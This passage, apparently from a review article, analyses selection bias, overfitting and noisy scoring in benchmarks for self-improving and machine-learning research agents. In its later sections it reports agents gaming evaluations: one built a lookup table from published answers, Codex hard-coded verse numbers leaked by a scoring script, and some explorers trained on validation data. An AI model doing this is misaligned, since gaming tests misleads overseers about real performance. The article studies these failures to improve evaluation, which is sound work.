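Ursekar and colleagues also varied the optimiser's budget from 2 to 32 evaluations, with three runs for each budget and task. On GAIA, the score rose from 11.9% with 2 evaluations to 19.5% with 8, then fell to 17.0% with 32. They suggest that the optimiser's changes to the prompts become less reliable as the search gets longer.

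A fall of 2.5 points on 87 questions is about two questions. If the noise in every run were independent, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fall could easily be chance. The rise of 7.6 points is more convincing, at a little over two standard errors. But an optimiser with eight evaluations has more chances to get a lucky validation score than one with two. In the worst case, with equally good versions and independent noise, luck alone would add 3 to 4 points.

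In this experiment, Ursekar and colleagues reran the winning version on the 87 questions before recording its score. A second run removes some of the selection bias, because language models are partly random and can get a question right once and wrong the next time. It can't remove the bias from the choice of questions, since a version that happens to suit these 87 will suit them again.

This may help explain why the default configuration scored 26% on GAIA in the main experiment but 19.5% in the budget experiment, with the same model, splits and budget. The paper mentions a second evaluation only for the budget experiment, so the 26% may include luck that the 19.5% does not. Each score comes from three runs, so chance could also account for much of the difference.

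#### Selection by the evaluators

Evaluators can introduce selection bias themselves when they choose which result to report. In one of VeRO's case studies, Ursekar and colleagues ran 16 optimisations of a simple target agent and 16 of a more sophisticated one, then measured the results on the 87 GAIA questions. They highlight the largest gains, 11.5 points for the simple agent and 6.9 for the sophisticated one, but the averages over each agent's 16 runs are 5.7 and 2.7. The paper reports the result of every run, so readers can calculate these averages.

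Another case study used all 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, a command-line benchmark, for both optimisation and scoring. The paper discloses this and excludes the result from its five-task average. The best of three runs raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 33, with 12 newly solved and 6 no longer solved. If each of those 18 changes were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

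#### A three-way split of GAIA

Ursekar and colleagues considered dividing their 137 GAIA questions into three sets, such as 40, 47 and 50, but decided against it because individual questions would then have too much influence on the scores. The loss of precision would have been modest, however. For a true score of 20%, the standard error is 4.3 points on 87 questions and 5.7 on 50.

The same group's next benchmark, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), did divide the 165 public questions three ways, with 33 for development, 66 for validation and 66 for testing. The optimiser has to choose its final version before anyone scores it on the test questions, so the score no longer comes from the questions used to make that choice. With 66 questions, the standard error is about 4.9 points, only slightly more than with 87.

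### Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyperagents* also mixes splits, but only for selection. The paper describes agents that rewrite their own code, including the part that decides how to rewrite it. Each new version joins an archive, and versions with higher scores are more likely to become the starting point for further changes. The splits differ between the paper's four domains:

| Domain | Data used for selection | Data behind the reported score |
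|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 100 validation papers | 100 test papers |
| Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems | 100 validation solutions | 100 test solutions |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | Training task (walking forward) | Different task (raising its body as high as possible) |
| Coding | 60 training tasks | Full benchmark |

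Paper review and mathematics grading have validation splits because agents that imitate human judgements were expected to overfit more easily to the training data. Mixing validation scores with other scores can make the choice of agent better in some domains than in others. It doesn't inflate the results for paper review, grading or robotics, because those scores come from tasks that weren't used to select agents. On paper review, for example, the median test accuracy after the search was 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for an existing reviewer agent designed by people.

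Coding is a partial exception. The benchmark is Polyglot, a collection of programming exercises in several languages, and the splits come from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which introduced the self-rewriting system that *Hyperagents* extends. Both papers give scores for 50 of the training tasks and for the full benchmark:

| System | 50 training tasks | Gain | Full benchmark | Gain |
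|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% to 38.0% | 24.0 | 14.2% to 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Hyperagents | 14.0% to 34.0% | 20.0 | 8.4% to 26.7% | 18.3 |

*Hyperagents* is inconsistent about what the full benchmark contains. An appendix describes it as 165 unseen tasks, but the main text calls it "largely" unseen, which implies some overlap with the 60 training tasks. The percentages suggest the main text is right. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores of 14.2% and 30.7% correspond to 32 and 69 solved tasks out of 225, which is 60 plus 165. No whole number of tasks out of 165 gives either percentage. The starting score of 8.4% in *Hyperagents* also fits 225 tasks but not 165.

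The full benchmark therefore seems to include all 60 training tasks, which make up 27% of it. If the final hyperagent solved 34% of those 60, it solved about 24% of the 165 unseen tasks, and the reported 26.7% overstates its performance on them by 2.7 points. The same calculation gives about 28% for the Darwin Gödel Machine instead of 30.7%. Both systems still improved a great deal on tasks that were not used in their search.

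Both systems scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 training tasks, but selection may not explain both gaps. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at about the same level on both sets, so its gap appeared during the search. The first hyperagent scored 5.6 points lower on the full benchmark before any search, which suggests that the training tasks were easier for it. Neither explanation is certain, because its starting score on the 50 training tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

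*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports two kinds of score in its abstract. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the reported rise from 20.0% to 50.0% was measured on the subset of tasks that guided the search. There is no score on the remaining SWE-bench tasks.

The paper also tests the best agent from the SWE-bench search on Polyglot, which was not used in that search. It scored 28.9%, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot search, so most of the Polyglot improvement doesn't seem to depend on familiarity with particular tasks. In the reverse test, the agent from the Polyglot search scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Either the 30-point gain on SWE-bench is partly specific to the tasks used in the search, or searching on Polyglot produced fewer improvements that carry over to other tasks.

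*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies this kind of separation to a whole suite. One set of tasks guides the search, and four other benchmarks that did not affect the selection are used to measure the result. The improvements carried over to these benchmarks, and some of the largest were in weather forecasting, which was not among the selection tasks.

### When a validation split is a fair test

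A suite can combine validation and test splits without selection bias if nobody used the validation data to choose anything. Quang, Quang and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *ALRA*, which doesn't involve a research agent. They trained small language models to imitate a larger one and compared their training method with eight others on nine benchmarks.

They followed a fixed rule, using the official test split if its labels were public and usable (five benchmarks) and the public validation split otherwise (four benchmarks). The paper lists the benchmarks in each group. For the smaller experiments on the method's design that needed validation data, they used separate sets from three of the benchmarks.

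Quang and colleagues also removed the most obvious opportunity for selection, which is choosing among the many intermediate versions of a model that a training run produces. Researchers often report the version with the best validation score, but Quang and colleagues always reported the last one, after a fixed amount of training, so benchmark scores could not influence the choice. For that choice, the four validation splits were therefore just as held out as the five test splits.

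The published scores make it possible to check whether the validation tasks favoured the new method. For each model size, the table compares its lead over the strongest competing method on the two groups of benchmarks:

| Model size | Lead on the 5 test splits | Lead on the 4 validation splits | Lead on all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 1.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 million parameters | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

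The lead is smaller on the validation splits for both sizes, but it should be larger there if selection on those splits had produced it. Each method had only one training run per size, and the paper doesn't claim that small differences are statistically significant.

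## How much do agents lose by choosing on validation scores?

MLE-bench takes its final scores from test data, so an agent that picks its submission by validation score doesn't inflate its result, but it can still miss medals by submitting the wrong candidate. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues estimated this loss by choosing the final candidates by test score instead, which raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. But part of that increase is luck on the test set, and no agent could achieve it without the test labels.

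### The agents and the tasks

Toledo and colleagues built AIRA-dojo, a software environment for running many research agents at once without interference. Each run had an isolated container with one H200 GPU, where the agent could execute any Python code. A run could last up to 24 hours, and any one script up to four hours. The tasks were the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite.

The main experiments used 20 runs per competition with the language model DeepSeek R1 and 10 with OpenAI's o3. The recommended minimum in MLE-bench's guidelines is three. Toledo and colleagues found that the ranking of agents can easily change with so few runs, and they recommend at least 10.

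They compared four agents. All four submitted the candidate with the best validation score, normally from five-fold cross-validation, but they chose which candidates to develop further in different ways:

- **AIDE** always works on the candidate with the best validation score, apart from fixing scripts that crash. This is called greedy search.
- **AIRA-greedy** searches in the same way but gives the language model better instructions. For example, it asks for simple solutions first and more complex ones later.
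- **AIRA-MCTS** uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends time on less promising branches. At each fork it follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average validation score found in that branch, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c sets how much to favour neglected branches.
- **AIRA-evo** keeps a small population of candidates. Those with higher validation scores are more likely to become parents of new candidates, which then replace the weakest.

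With DeepSeek R1, AIDE won medals in 39.6% of runs, and AIRA-MCTS, the best of the four agents, won them in 47.7%. The computing environment mattered about as much as the agent's design. With o1-preview, AIDE won medals in 35.2% of runs in earlier published results and in 45.9% in AIRA-dojo, which uses a much more powerful GPU than MLE-bench recommends.

### Validation medals and test medals

Toledo and colleagues plotted two medal rates for AIDE over its 24-hour runs, both based on the candidate AIDE would have submitted if the run had stopped at each point. One rate is how often that candidate's test score earned a medal, and the other is how often its validation score would have earned one if used as the test score.

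The validation-based rate kept rising throughout the run, while the test-based rate levelled off and then fell slightly. A user who saw only the validation scores would have thought that progress continued in the later hours. The three AIRA agents had smaller gaps between the two rates.

The gap can widen even when the agent chooses well, because selection bias grows with the number of candidates. The flat test curve is more worrying. The search may have stopped producing better candidates, or it may have produced them and the agent failed to submit them.

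### Replacing validation scores with test scores

To find out which explanation was right, Toledo and colleagues compared three conditions, using the agents that ran on DeepSeek R1:

| Scores that steer the search | Scores that pick the final candidate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | Normal operation |
| Validation | Test | Shows whether the normal search had found something better |
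| Test | Test | Shows what the agent could do with test scores throughout |

Using test scores throughout raised the medal rate for every agent:

| Agent | Gain over normal operation |
|---|---|
| AIRA-MCTS | 9.4 points |
| AIRA-evo | 12.4 points |
| AIRA-greedy | 15.0 points |
| AIDE | 16.6 points |

Most of this gain came from using test scores to choose the final candidate. When the search still used validation scores, this change alone raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. On 22 competitions, that is two or three more medals per full set of runs.

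For AIRA-MCTS and AIRA-evo, using test scores only to choose the final candidate closed the whole gap. Their searches guided by validation scores had already found candidates that did as well on the test data as any found by searches guided by test scores. For the two greedy agents, the same change closed more than 60% of the gap, so guiding the search with validation scores accounts for at most about 6 or 7 points. Greedy search probably loses more this way because it is more likely to get stuck on a candidate after one inflated score. Tree search averages that score with others from the same branch, and evolutionary search develops several candidates at once.

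Toledo and colleagues conclude that better final selection is a promising way to improve these agents. The experiment supports this, but it may understate the importance of the search. Oracle selection would find a good candidate even if a search guided by validation scores had produced mostly poor ones, whereas a real agent would have a much harder time recognising it. A fourth condition, with the search guided by test scores and the final choice based on validation scores, would show how much a better-guided search helps without oracle selection.

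### How much of the gain is luck?

Oracle selection picks the highest of many noisy test scores, so it has the same selection bias as choosing by validation score. On the same candidates, its test score is never lower than that of the agent's choice, and it is usually higher even if the agent chose as well as anyone could.

The earlier example of 100 candidates shows how large this effect can be. Their true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the validation split has 500 examples. Suppose the test split also has 500 examples and its noise is independent. On average:

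| Candidate | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Best test score (oracle selection) | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| Highest true accuracy | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Oracle selection appears to gain 3.2 points, but the whole gain would disappear on fresh data because the candidate it picks is no better than the one with the best validation score. Even choosing by each candidate's true accuracy would gain only 1.3 points.

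The test score can also be less precise than the validation score. MLE-bench usually makes its test split from 10% of the labelled data, and five-fold cross-validation scores a candidate on all of the remaining 90%. With nine times as many examples, the cross-validation score has about a third of the test score's standard error. In such a task, oracle selection could pick a worse candidate than the agent did and still get a higher test score.

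Better selection could still recover medals lost to the faulty or inconsistent scoring code described earlier, losses that sample size doesn't account for. *AIRA2* (2026), a later paper from Meta, attributes the apparent overfitting in earlier work to this general kind of noisy evaluation rather than to memorised data.

Luck matters more when runs are judged by medals, because a tiny difference in score can decide whether a run counts as a success. Chan and colleagues list three Lite competitions in which the top human score is barely better than the median, so a little luck on the test set can be enough for a medal. In a later set of runs, AIRA-greedy with o3 won a medal every time in two of the 22 competitions, never in five, and sometimes in the other 15. Both bad choices and luck could therefore have affected many of the results.

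The gain of 9 to 13 points is best read as an upper limit on what better final selection could achieve with the same candidates. Toledo and colleagues used the same test labels to choose the candidates and to measure the gain, so we can't tell from their results how much of it is real. One way to find out would be to divide each test set in two, choose by the scores on one half and measure the medal rate on the other.

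### Submitting three candidates

Toledo and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to submit several candidates and count only the best. They ranked each run's candidates by validation score, took the top k and reported the highest test score among them. With three candidates, performance rose by a further 10%. (The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.)

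This is still oracle selection, but from a shortlist. Suppose three candidates are equally good and each has a 30% chance of scoring above the bronze threshold. If their noise is independent, at least one will do so in 66% of runs. Similar candidates tend to succeed or fail together, so the real increase over 30% would be smaller, but there would be some increase even if the ranking were useless.

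Toledo and colleagues repeated the calculation with k candidates picked at random. This is a fairer comparison because both methods get the same number of tries on the test set. The top candidates by validation score did better than the random ones, especially for AIRA-MCTS and AIRA-evo. Validation scores can therefore produce a useful shortlist, even if they often rank the wrong candidate first.

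*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often validation scores favor the worse solution. In its tests, validation scores correctly predicted which of two solutions would do better on test data 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper attributes the errors to overfitting and differences between the splits. Some probably also come from noise in the test scores or from pairs that were almost equally good, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

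If a benchmark allows three submissions, the medal rate of an agent that uses all three isn't comparable with that of an agent that submits one. Someone who needs a single model would still need more labelled data to choose among the three.

### Longer searches

Toledo and colleagues tested whether giving agents more time is pointless or even harmful if the test medal rate levels off within a day. They ran AIDE, AIRA-greedy and AIRA-MCTS for up to five days, with 10 runs per competition.

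AIDE made no further progress, but the two AIRA agents kept improving well beyond 24 hours. AIRA-MCTS began to decline after about 50 hours, although it had lost the least from using validation scores in the one-day experiment. AIRA-greedy improved for longer, peaking at about 53% before it declined too. Validation-based medal rates kept rising, and both agents ended with gaps about as wide as AIDE's.

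The flat curve in the one-day experiment was therefore specific to AIDE, and better instructions for the language model postponed the problem. The 53% peak was also chosen in hindsight. An agent couldn't have known to stop there, because its validation scores were still rising.

Medal rates have risen a great deal since then. On all 75 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA-greedy with o3 reached 31.6% in 2025. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48, and Li and colleagues report 80.0%. The extra day brought Pro² Agent four more medals, with no sign of a decline, but each figure comes from a single run per competition.

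### Selection loss in newer agents

The loss from choosing on validation scores appears to be smaller for some newer agents, though it depends heavily on how they work. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their basic agent, mentioned earlier, with three other arrangements on the same 14 MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours per run:

| Arrangement | Medal rate, best validation score | Medal rate, oracle selection | Difference |
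|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 points |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 points |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 points |
| Three agents that send each other messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 points |

The three independent agents together produced candidates that were about as good as the single agent's, judged by medals, but the final choice among those candidates was worse. A likely reason is that each agent writes its own validation code, so the scores aren't comparable. An agent with an optimistic scoring method can then win the final selection with a mediocre candidate.

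Another experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, on 29 tasks, fits this explanation. One agent working in a single long session lost 1.9 percentile points compared with oracle selection, while a series of independent attempts lost 6.8. They suggest that the long session lost less because the agent kept using the same validation code. They also note that part of any such loss is noise and so unavoidable.

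*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent gains by choosing among complete attempts. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, including speeding up software, training language models and designing aircraft. It gives 0 points for matching the starting solution and 100 for reaching an estimated ceiling. Each of 14 models made eight attempts at each task. For the 21 tasks that allowed it, Cole and colleagues scored every attempt both on the cases given to the agents and on hidden test cases.

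Choosing the attempt with the best score on the given cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice. Oracle selection gained about twice as much, so choosing on the given cases lost about 6 points relative to the oracle, though some of the oracle's gain is again luck. The gain from choosing on the given cases was real, however, because this method still clearly beat a random choice when Cole and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks with new test cases.

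Choosing by the visible scores recovered 71% of the oracle's gain on machine learning tasks, but only 34% on software tasks. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Across tasks, the more the visible scores overstated performance, the less useful they were for choosing.

Within a single run, the loss was smaller. An agent's last submission, which was the one that counted, scored less than 2 points below its best submission. This comparison leaves out versions that the agent never submitted, so it isn't directly equivalent to Toledo and colleagues' search through every candidate.

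Making several attempts also leaves less time for each one. In a randomised test on five tasks, Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs. When there were two runs, they kept the result with the better visible score. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher, and would still have scored 3.4 points higher if an oracle had picked the better of the two half-length runs.

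Sometimes the choice of which version to submit hardly matters. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents build other agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each used held-out training tasks to choose an earlier version of the model they were training. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version, and its result differed from the others' by no more than noise.

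## Is the gap caused by overfitting or by noisy evaluation?

In the experiments by Toledo and colleagues, validation scores kept rising after test results had levelled off. One explanation is overfitting. The search repeatedly uses the same validation examples, so its candidates gradually adapt to quirks of those examples. The other explanation is noisy evaluation. Some candidates get misleading scores because they use different random splits, their scoring code has a bug, or a program misreads their output. The search then keeps the candidates whose scores are most inflated by these errors.

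The two explanations call for different remedies. If agents overfit, evaluators need to limit the feedback or supply fresh validation data. If the scores are unreliable, correcting the scoring program might be enough, and longer searches would help again.

The size of the gap can't settle the question, because both problems make the winner's validation score too high. Even a fixed split and flawless code give some candidates lucky scores, as in the example of 100 equally good models. But the explanations lead to different expectations when an experimenter changes the procedure:

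| Change to the procedure | If overfitting is the main cause | If noisy evaluation is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One correct program scores every candidate on the same examples | Test results still level off or fall | Test results keep improving |
| Unseen data, instead of the search data, pick the final candidate | The choice gets clearly better | The choice stays about as good |
| Each attempt starts afresh, without earlier scores | The gap shrinks | The gap can stay large |

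### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Researchers at Meta and two universities designed the agent in *AIRA2* partly to find out which explanation is right. Eight copies of a language-model agent work in parallel, each with its own GPU, and an evolutionary search decides which candidates they develop. The scoring procedure, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Before the search, a program randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for final selection. Every candidate and every repeat run uses the same division.
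2. The agents receive the training part with its labels. They never see the labels of the other two parts.
3. When an agent hands in a candidate, a program outside the agent scores it in a separate container.
4. The agent learns only the score on the search part. The same score determines which candidates the search builds on.
5. After the search ends, the program submits the candidate with the best score on the selection part, which has had no influence until then.
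6. The benchmark grades that candidate on the test split.

The program also records every candidate's test score but doesn't pass it to the agents or the search. The researchers could therefore calculate afterwards what oracle selection would have achieved.

They ran AIRA2 with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview on 30 MLE-bench competitions, 20 of them of medium difficulty, for 72 hours and three runs each. In a comparison version without the protocol, agents made their own splits, often for cross-validation, and reported their own scores, as AIDE does. The mean percentile ranks were:

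| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours, which are smaller than the gains in its table. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the standard errors of the percentile ranks are around 4 points and the gain is large either way. The gain also already includes any loss from training on less data, since the protocol withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training and AIRA2 doesn't retrain the winner on the full set.

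The medal rate at 24 hours rose from 46.5% to 57.8%. This 11.3-point gain is about as large as the 9 to 13 points that Toledo and colleagues gained by choosing final candidates by their test scores, but AIRA2 did not use the test labels. The comparison is rough because the agents, language models and competitions differ, but it suggests that much of the loss in the 2025 experiments was real and avoidable, and that luck on the test set explains only part of it.

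### The case for noise

Removing the protocol changes several things at once. The splits can vary, the agents write the scoring code and can see the validation labels, and the same data are used to guide the search and pick the winner. The agents also have more data to train on. A difference of 15 or 20 points can't show which of these changes matters.

The paper gives an example of bad scoring code. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would tie, an agent's program stored the outcomes as names but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned an error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that selects candidates by this score will never replace this one, because no other candidate can have a lower error.

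Longer searches make such accidents more likely. If 1% of candidates had a bug like this, a search with 100 candidates would include at least one about 63% of the time. On a plot of validation and test results, this would look just like overfitting, even though no candidate had adapted to any example.

The paper's main argument for noise comes from a second comparison, within the runs that used the protocol. The researchers picked the final candidate once by its score on the search part and once by its score on the selection part. If all candidates had been fixed in advance and the two parts were the same size, both methods would work equally well on average. A clear advantage for the selection part would therefore mean that the search had adapted to the search part. The two methods differed only marginally, and test performance kept rising with both. Oracle selection would have gained only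 about 4 more percentile points.

This is good evidence that AIRA2's agents did little harmful overfitting under the protocol. It is weaker evidence about why agents without the protocol stopped improving, because the protocol also removes the easiest ways to overfit. An agent that runs its own cross-validation has all the validation labels in its working folder and can study the examples it gets wrong, which AIRA2's agents couldn't do under the protocol.

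The comparison can also miss some overfitting. Both methods choose from the same candidates, so if the search had pushed all of them towards quirks of the search part, selecting on the selection part could only yield the least affected one. The comparison can't detect inflation that affects every candidate's score equally, because that doesn't change the choice.

AIRA2 may also have tried too few candidates to overfit much. The paper estimates that an agent with one GPU can try about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight GPUs would try 24 to 480 candidates in three days. The researchers expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

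The paper describes performance without the protocol as peaking early and then getting worse, but the results in its table are closer to a plateau. Between 24 and 72 hours, the percentile rank fell by only 0.5 points and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

Results from other teams, however, make noisy evaluation a more plausible explanation. In experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, independent attempts had a larger selection loss than any of the three methods in which each attempt built on an earlier one. Independent attempts never see each other's validation scores, so they can't adapt to them. Their separately written scoring code is a more plausible cause of the loss.

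Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every round of rewriting in one of their settings, and the final improvement was no larger. This suggests that reusing the same examples was not the main problem, but the experiment had only three runs and could have missed a modest benefit.

Varying the random split is probably not the main source of noise in the MLE-bench runs either. Schneider and colleagues found that giving each configuration a new split slightly improved the final choice in ordinary tuning. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows that cross-validation with many repeated splits makes comparisons between methods much more stable on small datasets. An agent's cross-validation could be more precise than AIRA2's fixed 10% if done properly. Bugs and mismatched scoring rules therefore seem more likely to be the main source, though AIRA2's experiments don't isolate their effects.

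Neither overfitting nor noisy evaluation accounts for agents that find the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found sound methods in only 6 of those. For a set of questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table from the published answers and scored a perfect 1.0. In a case like this the test score is invalid, so comparing it with the validation score may not reveal the problem.

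### Retests, short prompts and one-bit feedback

The same worry about overfitting arose before research agents existed, because human researchers had spent years adjusting their models after each result on the test sets of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures. Models did noticeably worse on the new images, but those that scored higher on the old test sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too. Comparisons on the old test sets were therefore still meaningful, and overfitting was probably not the main reason for the drop. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues from the same year supported the same conclusion.

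Bertran and colleagues tested a possible reason for this on agents. A researcher may look at benchmark scores hundreds of times, but the successful strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a model type, an optimiser and a few settings, which leaves little room to fit accidents of the validation data.

They used eight tasks: four on tables and images (census data, synthetic gene data and two image collections), two on text (judging sentiment and language modelling), one on image generation and one on predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers. Each had separate training, validation and holdout splits. Most validation splits had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. The agents all ran on Claude Opus:

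1. An "explorer" searched for good models, in some cases for several hundred rounds. It saw one validation score per model and none of the validation examples. Each new best score counted as a checkpoint.
2. A second agent read the explorer's logs and best code, and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments).
3. A fresh agent received this description, the training data and some starter code, and built the model. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's work.
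4. The experimenters scored the new model and compared it with the explorer's.

The explorer's validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. At 38 of the 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's validation result was better than the explorer's or no more than 5% worse. The three exceptions were on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Fresh agents given an empty description got only about as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions did carry useful information. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, a 16-token description was enough, but performance dropped sharply with 8 tokens.

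The 5% criterion is lenient. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, the copy can be 4.7 points worse and still pass, so the criterion could miss a few points of overfitting. The small differences between the explorer's validation and holdout scores are stronger evidence that little overfitting occurred.

Short descriptions also come with a mathematical guarantee, but a weak one. A vocabulary of V tokens allows at most V^(B+1) descriptions of up to B tokens, and this number can replace k in the earlier formula for candidates fixed in advance. If V is 50,000, a 32-token description and 5,000 validation examples give a margin of about 19 points. The guarantee applies only to the fresh agent's model, not to the explorer's original.

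#### One-bit feedback

In another set of runs, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best validation score so far, which is one bit of feedback per model. The idea comes from the Ladder, a leaderboard method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions. The Ladder also updates only when a submission beats the current best, but it shows a rounded score instead of a yes or no.

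With one-bit feedback, it becomes possible to count every path the search could take. Suppose the explorer can submit up to 50 models and has to stop after 7 improvements. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, its behaviour depends only on the sequence of yes and no answers. The first model always counts as an improvement. The number of sequences that can lead to improvement number j is therefore at most

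N_j = 49 choose (j − 1).

If δ_j is the tolerated failure probability for that improvement and n the number of validation examples, the margin is

√(ln(2N_j/δ_j)/2n).

This is the formula for candidates fixed in advance, with N_j in place of k. For 5,000 examples and a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement. For the seventh, N_j is about 14 million, but the margin is only 4.7 points. With exact scores, the margin would be more than 20 points after 50 models.

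A tighter version of the formula for classification gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The guarantee requires the evaluator to fix both limits in advance. It also assumes that the language model didn't memorise validation examples during its own training, which is hard to rule out for datasets as widely available as CIFAR-10.

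On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did at least as well on holdout data as those with exact scores. The agents apparently gained little from the exact numbers. They were mostly choosing between strategies that differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient, and differences of that size are less likely to be due to the particular validation split.

These experiments don't test the noise explanation directly, because an outside program scored every model on the same, usually large, validation split. They show that agents can search for a long time under these conditions without overfitting much, which is consistent with the results under AIRA2's protocol.

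### When agents overfit

Bertran and colleagues also made the same kind of agent overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. On several tasks, they also made the validation split much smaller (200 images instead of 5,000 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

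The agents overfit mostly by training on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on the validation examples, others mixed them into the training data, and on two tasks agents switched to training on validation data alone. This is a much cruder form of overfitting than gradually adapting to scores. It didn't require the small splits or wrong labels, since the agents also trained on validation data in the three tasks where only the instructions and the access had changed.

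When fresh agents tried to reproduce the models from 128-token descriptions, they fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. An evaluator could treat such a shortfall as a warning sign of overfitting even without a holdout split, although it might not reveal subtler cases.

An agent can also overfit without training on the wrong data, if there are few examples and many ways to fit them. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a cheaper way to test AI models that operate computers. It had the results of six models on 107 tasks, and had to choose 32 of the tasks and a formula that would predict each model's score on all 107. A program validated each method by fitting it to five models and predicting the score of the sixth, with each model left out in turn.

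Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so some will fit six models almost perfectly by chance. The same procedure scored all the candidates, so varying splits or mismatched scoring rules are unlikely to explain the gap. However, one unseen model is too few to estimate precisely how the methods would do on others.

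#### Coding agents on Quran recitations

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) shows overfitting on a practical task from a service that checks people reciting the Quran from memory. A program receives an automatic transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses, divide the text between them and reject recordings that contain no recitation. The score is the sum of the three error rates, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

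Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, attempted the task. Each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments, and each run started from an empty program. The agent changed the program, ran a scoring script that it couldn't edit, and kept the change if the score improved.

In the first version of the experiment, the same 258 recordings were used to guide the search and calculate the final score. The script also printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. Codex led with an average score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code. But Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. Claude Code's programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers. Codex gained most of its lead late in the runs. After 13 experiments, about when Claude Code stopped,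 Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, against 0.062 to 0.088 for Claude Code.

For the second version, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings and told both agents about them. The scoring script no longer printed correct answers, and each run used a clean copy of the project. The paper calls the other 151 recordings the training split, but they also served as validation data, because the agent used its scores on them to choose which changes to keep.

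| Run | Experiments | Score on the training split | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

Neither agent's final programs contained memorised verse numbers this time. The average difference between the two scores was 0.052 for Claude Code and 0.231 for Codex. Codex's larger difference is weak evidence of much heavier overfitting, because most of it comes from one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, and the second Codex run failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that mistake, Codex's average difference would be about 0.065.

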